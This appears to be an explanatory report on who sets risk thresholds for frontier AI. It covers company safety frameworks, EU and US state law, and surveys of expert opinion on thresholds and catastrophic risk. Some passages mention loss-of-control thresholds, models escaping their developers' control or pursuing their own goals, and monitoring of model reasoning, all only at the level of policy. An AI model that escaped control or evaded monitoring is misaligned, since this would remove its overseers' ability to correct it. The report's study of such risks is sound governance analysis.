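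OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can reverse it.

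Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its September 2025 framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The SaferAI team gave Google DeepMind 10% for stating how much risk it accepts, because the company had not defined "severe". The company declined to state any acceptable level of risk for its loss-of-control thresholds, which it described as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". It leaves framework updates to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" but does not explain whether these bodies advise or decide.

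### What outside advice the companies record

The SaferAI team scored companies separately on seeking outside guidance, including public input, about how much risk to accept. Almost every company scored 0%. The highest score was 10%, for Google DeepMind, which mentioned "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums. No company described a process for setting its risk tolerance. Overall scores across 65 criteria ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

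These marks measure only what the companies wrote down, so a company that consulted the public without writing it down would still score zero. The criteria are also one expert group's view of good practice, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI had also helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. But the finding on public input depends little on the markers' judgement, because the companies had written almost nothing about it.

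The companies report more outside advice on testing than on how much risk to accept. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI promised that, under certain conditions, outsiders would test its safeguards. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

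Anthropic's current policy goes further than the version SaferAI scored. Once its models can automate AI research on a large scale, at least one "disinterested" outside expert must review its risk reports. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has already questioned the method behind a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. Such reviews can make Anthropic's estimates more credible, but they don't show that the people exposed to the risk accept it.

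### Thresholds revised under competition

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of the changes are clarifications, but others alter what the company has to do, and those did not need outside approval.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). In the same policy revision it extended the deadline to six months, saying this would avoid rushed and poorer tests. The reason is plausible, and the company deserves credit for reporting a small lapse that outsiders might not have noticed. Still, a regulated company that misses a deadline cannot normally extend it on its own authority.

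The threshold for AI research changed more. From March 2025, the first of Anthropic's two levels was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

The current threshold is much higher. Anthropic will count it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally multiply a model's effective training computation by 9 in a year, at the doubled rate they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

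When a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. A separate part of the new policy keeps some of that duty. Anthropic also concedes that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible. The timing doesn't prove that the company moved the threshold because a model was close to it. But outsiders can't find out whether it did, because the same company set the threshold, ran the tests and rewrote the policy.

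Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of competition. The earlier version committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It now separates what it will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also describes its public safety goals as "not hard commitments".

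This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company may achieve little. But it depends on Anthropic's forecast of how rivals will behave, and Anthropic gains from continuing. The company also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode lists the rewrite among Anthropic's failures because it dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered by listing costly decisions that Anthropic had made anyway, including the delay to Mythos.

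As a remedy, Anthropic proposes that third parties decide which developers must prove their models safe and whether the proof is good enough. If its account of competition is correct, companies will not reliably keep strict thresholds on their own, and the case for an outside body is stronger than it was in 2023.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit OpenAI but set no minimum level of protection. If the rival's safeguards stopped 80% of dangerous requests, OpenAI would still be more protective if its own rate fell from 99% to 81%. The remaining check is the judgement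 about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

xAI went furthest. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

### OpenAI applies its own threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full cyber abilities.

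The case shows that a voluntary threshold can have real effects. OpenAI gave its flagship product its most alarming label, though no law required it to, and restricted what most customers could do with the model. A company interested only in sales would have found a reason to use the lower label, High.

But nobody outside OpenAI could tell in advance what would count as an adequate response. According to the SaferAI team, the framework described the security measures for High models in detail but not those for Critical models. It also committed the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI therefore had to work out the standard itself. It did so, decided that Astra met the standard and approved the release, all within a month of its first warning. It may have judged correctly, but if an independent regulator had reached the same decision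 from the same evidence, the public would have had more reason to accept it.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way out of this competition on 30 November 2026, in the essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. They favour perplexity as the main measure, alongside other tests, and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

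A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 to the three tokens of a short text. Its log-perplexity is about 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5, which is equivalent to choosing between two and a half equally likely options. GPT-4's score of 0.91 is close to this log-perplexity. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.7, which correspond to a choice between about two options, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

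In his essay of 22 November, Pachocki defends the measure by pointing to its history. OpenAI's models became fluent in conversation at a score of about 0.99 and began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Nobody knew beforehand that those abilities would appear at those scores. He reported the scores on OpenAI's internal codebase because the company relies on those most.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate. In an invented example, two models answer ten questions that each have two possible answers. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on six questions and 0.4 on four, so it picks correctly six times. The second gives the right answer 0.6 on nine questions and 0.4 on one, so it picks correctly nine times. The first still has the lower log-perplexity, 0.43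 against 0.55, because it was much more confident when it was right.

A bigger problem for a limit is that the measure misses much of the progress in AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the improvement came from teaching models to reason after their initial training. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go far below GPT-4's score, they could still have built GPT-5.2. A limit would therefore have to rely heavily on the other tests that Altman and Brockman mention but have not specified.

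The proposal has had some support. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to base limits on. Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, measured on OpenAI's test set. The two companies' scores are comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use the test set and both companies divide text into tokens the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, noted that other comparisons would need a different unit and different test texts.

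OpenAI currently chooses the test text and therefore has some control over the limit. An outside body could write its own test and keep it secret from every developer, but it would also need access to the unfinished models, which only the developers can provide. Mowshowitz suggests that American securities law could prevent Anthropic from even publishing a score until mid-December, because it had only recently sold shares to the public.

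Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Pachocki suggests one possible milestone, a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Somebody would have to decide whether a new method was good enough. The essay acknowledges that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment" but doesn't assign that judgment to anyone. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

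Altman and Brockman leave the largest question, how far AI should exceed human intelligence, to society, while asking developers to agree on common standards. These tasks overlap, because a group of companies that set a first limit at 0.7 would already have partly answered society's question. Calling on "society" does not constrain a company until a particular parliament or regulator has the power to refuse.

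### How European law divides the decision

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether it is. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

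The Commission can also bring a model below the figure under these rules. It can do so on its own initiative, using criteria such as the model's benchmark performance and number of users, or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, whom the Commission selects. The panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons, but the Commission is free to disagree.

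This panel comes closest in current law to an expert group with a role in AI thresholds. It can use its specialist knowledge to draw attention to a model that everyone else has missed, but it can't change the threshold or impose a duty on any developer.

The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it in May. The 10^25 figure is in the text they passed, but they gave the Commission power to amend it as technology changes. Either body can block an amendment by objecting within three months, or revoke the Commission's power. This is delegation in Dahl's sense because the elected body can take the decision back.

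Elected representatives had much less say over the capability thresholds. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from more than a thousand participants and published in July 2025. Parliament did not vote on it. A developer that signs the Code must write a framework that defines risk levels by what its models can do, including at least one level they have not yet reached. It must also explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

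The developer thus proposes both the threshold and the level of risk it considers tolerable. EU oversight starts from that proposal but still constrains the developer. The Commission's AI Office can question the proposal, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Casualty and damage figures in American state law

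California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk by applying the figures given earlier, 50 people or $1 billion, to a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

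Politicians chose these figures, and they could have chosen others. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at $500 million in damage. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, then adopted California's figure after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That dollar amount is at least a hundred times California's.

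Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and the legislature decides whether to act. The department's recommendations don't have to cover the casualty and damage figures, so changing those is left to the legislature alone. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and report every year, but only the legislature can change the harm figures, because they are set in the statute.

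The Californian figures specify how bad a harm must be, but the law describes how likely it must be only as "material". A capability threshold needs both severity and likelihood, and a developer could call a risk of 1 in 10,000 or of 1 in 100 immaterial. The law requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose them.

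The developer may also change its thresholds if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, though the SaferAI team says it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company with cautious thresholds is therefore easier to catch in a breach than one with vague thresholds, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

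Anthropic has one document for its voluntary safety policy and another for its legal duties. This is lawful and may be sensible, but the voluntary policy, which Anthropic presents as its main one, uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" rather than as California's legislature defined it. The compliance document covers the statutory definition. Calvin complains that this document is weaker and has no binding rules on the use of models inside the company.

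### Federal proposals

Congress has not set a threshold. According to Business Standard, Amodei argued in a June 2026 essay that voluntary commitments were no longer enough for some risks, and called for mandatory testing, outside assessment and government powers to restrict dangerous models. Anthropic's draft bill would have moved some of these decisions to the federal government. Calvin objected that it would override important parts of state law, apparently including states' ability to block dangerous models, while making it very hard for the federal government to block one. A national threshold would spare developers from following fifty sets of rules. But if Congress removed the states' powers and set a federal test that almost no model could fail, elected bodies would have less control than before.

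On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Altman has since suggested that perplexity could help the companies develop the standards they promised. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump's signature gives it some public authority because he is elected, but any threshold the companies agreed among themselves under it would still be their own decision.

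### What elected bodies chose and what they delegated

| Limit in law | Who chose it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^25 operations | Parliament and Council | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| EU: capability levels and acceptable risk under the Code | Each developer | The developer, with scrutiny by the AI Office |
| California: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Legislature and governor | The legislature |
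| California: 10^26 operations | Legislature and governor | The legislature, with yearly advice from officials |
| California: capability thresholds | Each large developer | The developer, which must publish its reasons |
| New York: the same casualty and damage figures | Legislature and governor | The legislature |

In Christiano's division of labour, citizens choose the aims and experts work out the means. European law nearly reverses this. Parliament set a threshold in computer operations, a technical matter that specialists could have handled, and left the acceptable level of risk to companies. California's legislature did better by choosing how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but it did not set an acceptable probability of one.

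Legislators had understandable reasons not to set capability thresholds themselves. They can defend a limit on computing operations without admitting that any number of deaths is tolerable, and politicians don't want to be on record accepting a 1 in 10,000 chance of a massacre. Developers also knew far more than legislators about what their models could do. But someone has to accept a probability of harm before a capability threshold can be set, and all three laws leave that decision to the developer.

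## What AI experts say when surveyed about thresholds and risks

AI experts might agree on an acceptable probability of catastrophe, but the two large studies that come closest to testing this didn't ask them for one. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts how thresholds should work and who should set them. A year later, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely AI was to cause various kinds of catastrophe by 2030.

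### Who should set thresholds

Schuett and colleagues worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. They invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI policy advisers and 111 were outside researchers. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any statement. Five of the statements were about who should set thresholds.

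| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

Of the 98 statements, respondents disagreed most with the first, which is close to current practice, followed by the second. Their other answers suggest why. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They were less worried about companies testing their own models, which they mildly supported (0.79), though they preferred accredited third parties (1.28).

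Stakeholder panels were the only clear favourite, but the wording helped them. The first three statements in the table all contain "solely", so an expert who wants governments to decide after hearing from others would have to reject "solely by governments". The statement about panels suggests a mixture of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. It leaves out who would choose the members, how they would settle disagreements and whether a parliament could overrule them, so a company lobbyist and a consumer advocate could both agree with it while imagining very different panels.

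The statement about governments and companies acting together is a fairer comparison, since it doesn't contain "solely" either. Panels still scored more than a full point higher. Respondents seem to want others involved besides officials and developers.

The list didn't include a legislature, treaty body, citizens' panel or group of independent experts, so the survey can't show whether AI experts would rather make the decision themselves or leave it to a parliament.

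### Differences between the private sector and everyone else

Schuett and colleagues also compared private-sector respondents with the rest and reported five statistically significant differences, none of them about who should set thresholds.

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute to pick out models for further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Have separate thresholds for open models, which anyone can download | −0.42 | 0.52 |
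| Companies should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| Derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

A commercial motive could explain two of these gaps. Respondents from private firms were less supportive of a trigger for outside scrutiny and of reporting to a public body. But "private sector" covers consultants and auditors as well as developers, and the respondents who agreed to be named include people from PwC, several small firms, Google and Microsoft.

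The comparison may also rest on only 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others, although about 25 of the 116 people who finished the survey worked in private firms. The averages suggest these group sizes. An average of 12 whole-number ratings is always a multiple of one-twelfth, as all five private-sector averages are, and the other five averages are all multiples of one thirty-third. The gaps are wide enough to take seriously, but 12 people are too few to represent an industry.

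### Where the public ranks

Respondents also rated six possible sources of advice for whoever sets the thresholds. Academic and research institutions came first (1.43), followed by civil society organisations (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). The public came last with 0.66, which still indicates mild agreement but is well below the score for AI companies, even though the same respondents were worried about those companies' conflicts of interest.

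Some respondents said that the public, including the people most at risk, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. This is a good reason to leave factual estimates to specialists, but not to leave them the choice of how much risk to tolerate. The statement referred only to "input", so it is unclear which of these the respondents had in mind.

The statements about how to justify a risk threshold have a similar problem. Respondents mildly supported expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), all to nearly the same degree. They were neutral about "revealed preferences" (−0.02).

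Revealed preferences are the risks that people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. An expert could want the public to decide and still reject these preferences as a guide, because drivers choose to drive, benefit from it and can slow down, whereas victims of a released pathogen would not have chosen the risk, benefited from it or been able to reduce it. No statement proposed asking people directly what risk they would accept.

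"Expert opinion" meant surveys of the level of risk that a diverse set of experts considers acceptable, so the respondents leaned towards letting specialists' own tolerance for risk guide a value judgement. Support for this method was weak, and the experts who favoured it may also have wanted an elected body to make the final decision. But a group that followed these rankings closely would start with little input legitimacy.

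### An open consultation that attracted specialists

Between July and October 2024 the OECD also ran an open consultation, partly to collect views that fixed statements would miss. Its *AI Futures* page invited comments from "all interested parties", and the organisers later extended the deadline by three weeks, according to the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. People heard about the consultation through a blog post, emails and LinkedIn, and most had to log in through an outside service to answer its six open questions.

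Schuett and colleagues counted 45 participants, though their list of names has 47 entries. Many were specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Francesca Rossi, a co-chair of the OECD expert group that launched the consultation. At least three participants had also taken the survey. *Comments of ACT* (2024), from The App Association, which represents small technology companies, shows that organised interests took part too. Two of the three papers that participants recommended most often had at least one participant as an author.

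Twelve of the 45 participants stressed expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. Another participant, sceptical of limits based on risk, wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Twenty-six thought that compute thresholds should only complement other kinds. These comments from informed people are useful, and the free format let participants question the survey's assumptions, but the answers are almost no evidence of what the general public wants.

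### Agreement on thresholds without agreement on levels

The experts broadly supported capability thresholds (1.13), red lines (1.01) and a threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25). They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a model had crossed a threshold (1.56, the highest score) and governments to be able to enforce the consequences (1.46). According to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, 27 countries and the European Union had already agreed to work on identifying thresholds.

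But none of the 98 statements gave a specific level of risk. In the invented pathogen example, someone who tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and someone who tolerates only 1 in 10,000 could both strongly agree that some level of risk is unacceptable, and their answers would count as consensus.

Agreement weakened as the statements became more specific. Nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. They had no clear view on whether there should be two tiers of risk threshold (0.02). Most thought that it was unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13) and that reliable ways of estimating risk were lacking (1.23). They agreed that a company should pause if a model exceeded a capability threshold and the company could not make it safe (0.83). But the statement about using capability thresholds to decide on pauses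 in general divided them more than almost any other.

Even the apparent agreement that thresholds are needed is uncertain, because Schuett and colleagues never asked whether thresholds were a good tool, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that they were. Sceptics could express their doubts only in the comments, and some did. Four participants objected that the fixed format didn't suit people who rejected its assumptions.

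Some respondents dropped out partway through, which adds to the uncertainty. About 160 people rated the first statements and about 113 rated the last. Between 126 and 128, a third of those invited, answered the question on who should set thresholds. People who dislike thresholds may well have ignored the invitation or given up early. Respondents also answered in 2024, before California's law and before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

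### How 272 experts rated the risk of catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues studied the size of the risk using a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the others. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025.

The researchers sorted the dangers of AI into 24 categories, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the categories in which they claimed expertise, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who gave 15 points to the top level was estimating a 15% chance of catastrophe within five years. Experts rated each category twice, once assuming business as usual, with no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective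 safeguards.

On average they put 18 of the 24 risks above 10% under business as usual. These five scored highest for overall severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
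| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | between 5% and 10% |

With safeguards, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

"Catastrophe" had a broad meaning here. It included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, a global collapse of democracy and several other kinds of harm, so an expert could expect a catastrophe in this sense without expecting anyone to die. Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, or 4% of the $500 billion that cybercrime already costs each year on the estimate given earlier. At least one panellist seems to have made the same calculation, judging the harm from discriminatory AI against a figure of $20 billion a year.

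The researchers first set the financial limit at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year. They concede that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line, which they chose only as a reference point. The headline count of 18 could therefore change if either the scale or the line were different.

The figures also can't be added up to give an overall probability of disaster. If 18 risks of 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the same few scenarios lay behind all the ratings, the chance could be as low as about 21%. In a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers warned against combining the figures because the categories overlap. The trade publication IDM nonetheless opened its story by saying that a panel of 272 experts had "found" a "very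 real risk" of international catastrophe. The panel's figures were estimates, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

Saeri and colleagues argue that many systems of risk management would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2% a year, roughly 20,000 times the loosest official limit given earlier for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The comparison is rough, because those limits apply to a single kind of activity and the panel's catastrophes include purely financial ones. The experts' forecasts may also be inaccurate, but even if the panel overestimated the risk a hundredfold, it would still be roughly 200 times that limit.

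This result is the most useful one for anyone who wants stricter rules, because people who disagree about where to set the limit can still agree that a risk of 2% a year exceeds it. But a regulator cannot use the result to choose between a limit of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 10,000.

### The disagreement behind the averages

The intervals in the table show how uncertain the average is, not how much the experts disagreed. If four-fifths of a panel put a risk at 5% and one-fifth put it at 85%, the average would be 21%, even though nobody on the panel believed that figure.

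Saeri and colleagues say that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, most of all where there were no past cases. In written comments on the danger of AI systems pursuing their own goals, one panellist doubted that any existing system was advanced enough to have its own goals, while another thought that catastrophe was "quite likely" without new safeguards.

Panellists also interpreted the categories differently. One counted drones in Ukraine as harm that dangerous AI capabilities had already caused. Those drones are very different from the self-copying systems that the definition also mentions.

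Panellists could also name the three risks that concerned them most, whatever their field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Concentration of power followed at 23.5% and large-scale disinformation at 22.1%. These experts did not agree on the main dangers, and a group writing a handful of thresholds would first have to agree on which dangers to cover.

The experts agreed more about who should act. Most gave developers of general-purpose models, governments and regulators the main responsibility for reducing the risks. They rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable but gave them little responsibility. "Affected stakeholders lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk," one expert wrote. That is a fair reason not to make them responsible for reducing risks, but who has the right to decide how much risk is acceptable is a separate question.

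### Who the experts are

Of the 211 panellists in the Delphi study who gave a region, 43.1% lived in North America and 36.0% in Europe. Asia, where more than half of humanity lives, accounted for 8.1%, and Oceania for 7.1%. Latin America and the Caribbean accounted for 1.4%, and Africa for 0.9%, or two people. Men made up 68.4% of the panel. The threshold survey was also skewed towards North America and Europe, with 61% of those who finished it living in the United States, Britain or France.

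Of the Delphi panellists who named their type of employer, nine (4.0%) worked for a frontier AI company, almost 70% worked at universities or other research organisations, and 5.3% worked for governments. The small share from companies makes direct capture less likely, but it doesn't rule out dependence through funding or job prospects, which the researchers did not report. It also means that few panellists could have seen unreleased models, to which a threshold would first apply.

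How the researchers recruited their experts matters as much as where the experts live. They emailed 826 people, some of whom other experts had recommended, and 163 of these took part. Most of the other participants seem to have come through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. To qualify, a person needed two years of relevant work or three contributions to research on AI risk and its governance. People who choose that field tend to think the risks are serious, and a programmer who thinks the subject is overblown probably wouldn't qualify or want to join. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

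Each panelist chose which risks to rate. The 34 who rated environmental harm considered themselves experts on it, and they may have been unusually concerned about it. It is unclear from the study how much their ratings reflect their knowledge and how much they reflect what drew them to the subject.

Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds. If those who left disagreed more with the majority, the final averages would make expert opinion look more settled than it was. The researchers also pre-filled each person's earlier answers to save time, so an unchanged answer could reflect conviction or haste.

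At least four people took part in both studies, so the two are not fully independent. Many Delphi panellists also co-authored the paper, although the core team designed the study and analysed the results. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of its employees were on the panel. The researchers say the bank did not influence the results, and a bank has no obvious reason to want a high or low estimate. An official body would still need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than a research project.

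Statisticians often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but that would be unreliable here. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population, so weighting the Delphi panel by population would give its two African members almost a fifth of the total weight.

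## How expert groups perform when their judgements can be checked

A survey records what experts believe, but to check whether they are right, researchers need questions whose answers will eventually be known. They have run such checks on experts in volcanoes, food poisoning, foreign politics and, more recently, AI. The results are evidence about an expert group's credibility, not its legitimacy.

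### What is gained by adding experts

Averaging many estimates works because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Averaging does not remove errors that the whole group shares. If 300 biologists have all relied on the same flawed study, the resulting error remains in their average.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation between experts' errors, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If a single expert's squared error averages σ², the squared error of a group's average is

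σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

where n is the number of experts. The part with n in it shrinks as the group grows, but the r stays. Dividing σ² by this expression gives the number of fully independent experts who would do equally well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Experts | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 22.5 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
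| 300 | 43.0 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 50 | 10 | 3.3 |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, no group can be worth more than 10 independent experts, and adding 260 experts raises this effective number only from 8.2 to 9.7. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out limits of this kind and found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

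The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, every pair's errors are equally correlated, and the group takes a plain average. Nobody seems to have measured r for experts on AI risk. In other fields, researchers who looked for large error correlations found them in very few experts, according to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020). That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out smaller correlations, such as 0.1. AI experts also read the same company reports and test results, and exchanging reasons in a Delphi study may spread mistakes as well as correct them.

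Drawing experts from several fields helps more than adding experts from the same field. Suppose a group has 40 experts, ten from each of four fields, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each field and 0.02 between fields. The group is equivalent to 16 independent experts, while 300 experts from a single field are equivalent to 9.7. For a threshold on biological weapons, a hundredth machine-learning researcher would probably add less than the first person who has run a virology laboratory.

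A group can waste this variety by giving every member an equal vote. Suppose that an outsider joins 300 experts from one field, and that she is as accurate as they are but makes mistakes unrelated to theirs. If her judgement gets about 9% of the weight, the effective number rises from 9.7 to 10.7, more than adding any number of experts from that field could achieve. If she gets one vote in 301, it rises by less than 0.1.

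### Cooke's method

Some experts are also better than others. In 1988 Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed testing experts first and giving more weight to those who do well. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes the procedure.

The analysts write target questions, which they can answer only by asking experts, and test questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the test questions or will learn them soon, but the experts don't. In one test question, 48 food-safety experts were asked how many of the 11,277 ground beef samples tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive. The answer was 200. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are no use as test questions because a good score on them does not predict how well an expert will do in her own field.

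For each question, an expert gives three figures. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.

An expert's calibration score measures whether the true values fall between her estimates as often as she said they would. About one true value in ten should fall outside her low and high estimates. If three out of ten do, she may just have been unlucky, since a well-calibrated expert would have three or more misses 7% of the time. The chance of five or more misses is 0.2%.

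The full score uses all four intervals that the three figures create. With N questions, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where sₖ is the share of true values that fell in interval k and pₖ is the share that should have. A higher T means a worse fit. The analyst then converts T into the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would fit at least this badly by chance, using a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The following results are invented.

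| Ten test questions | Below low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high figure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Careful expert | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

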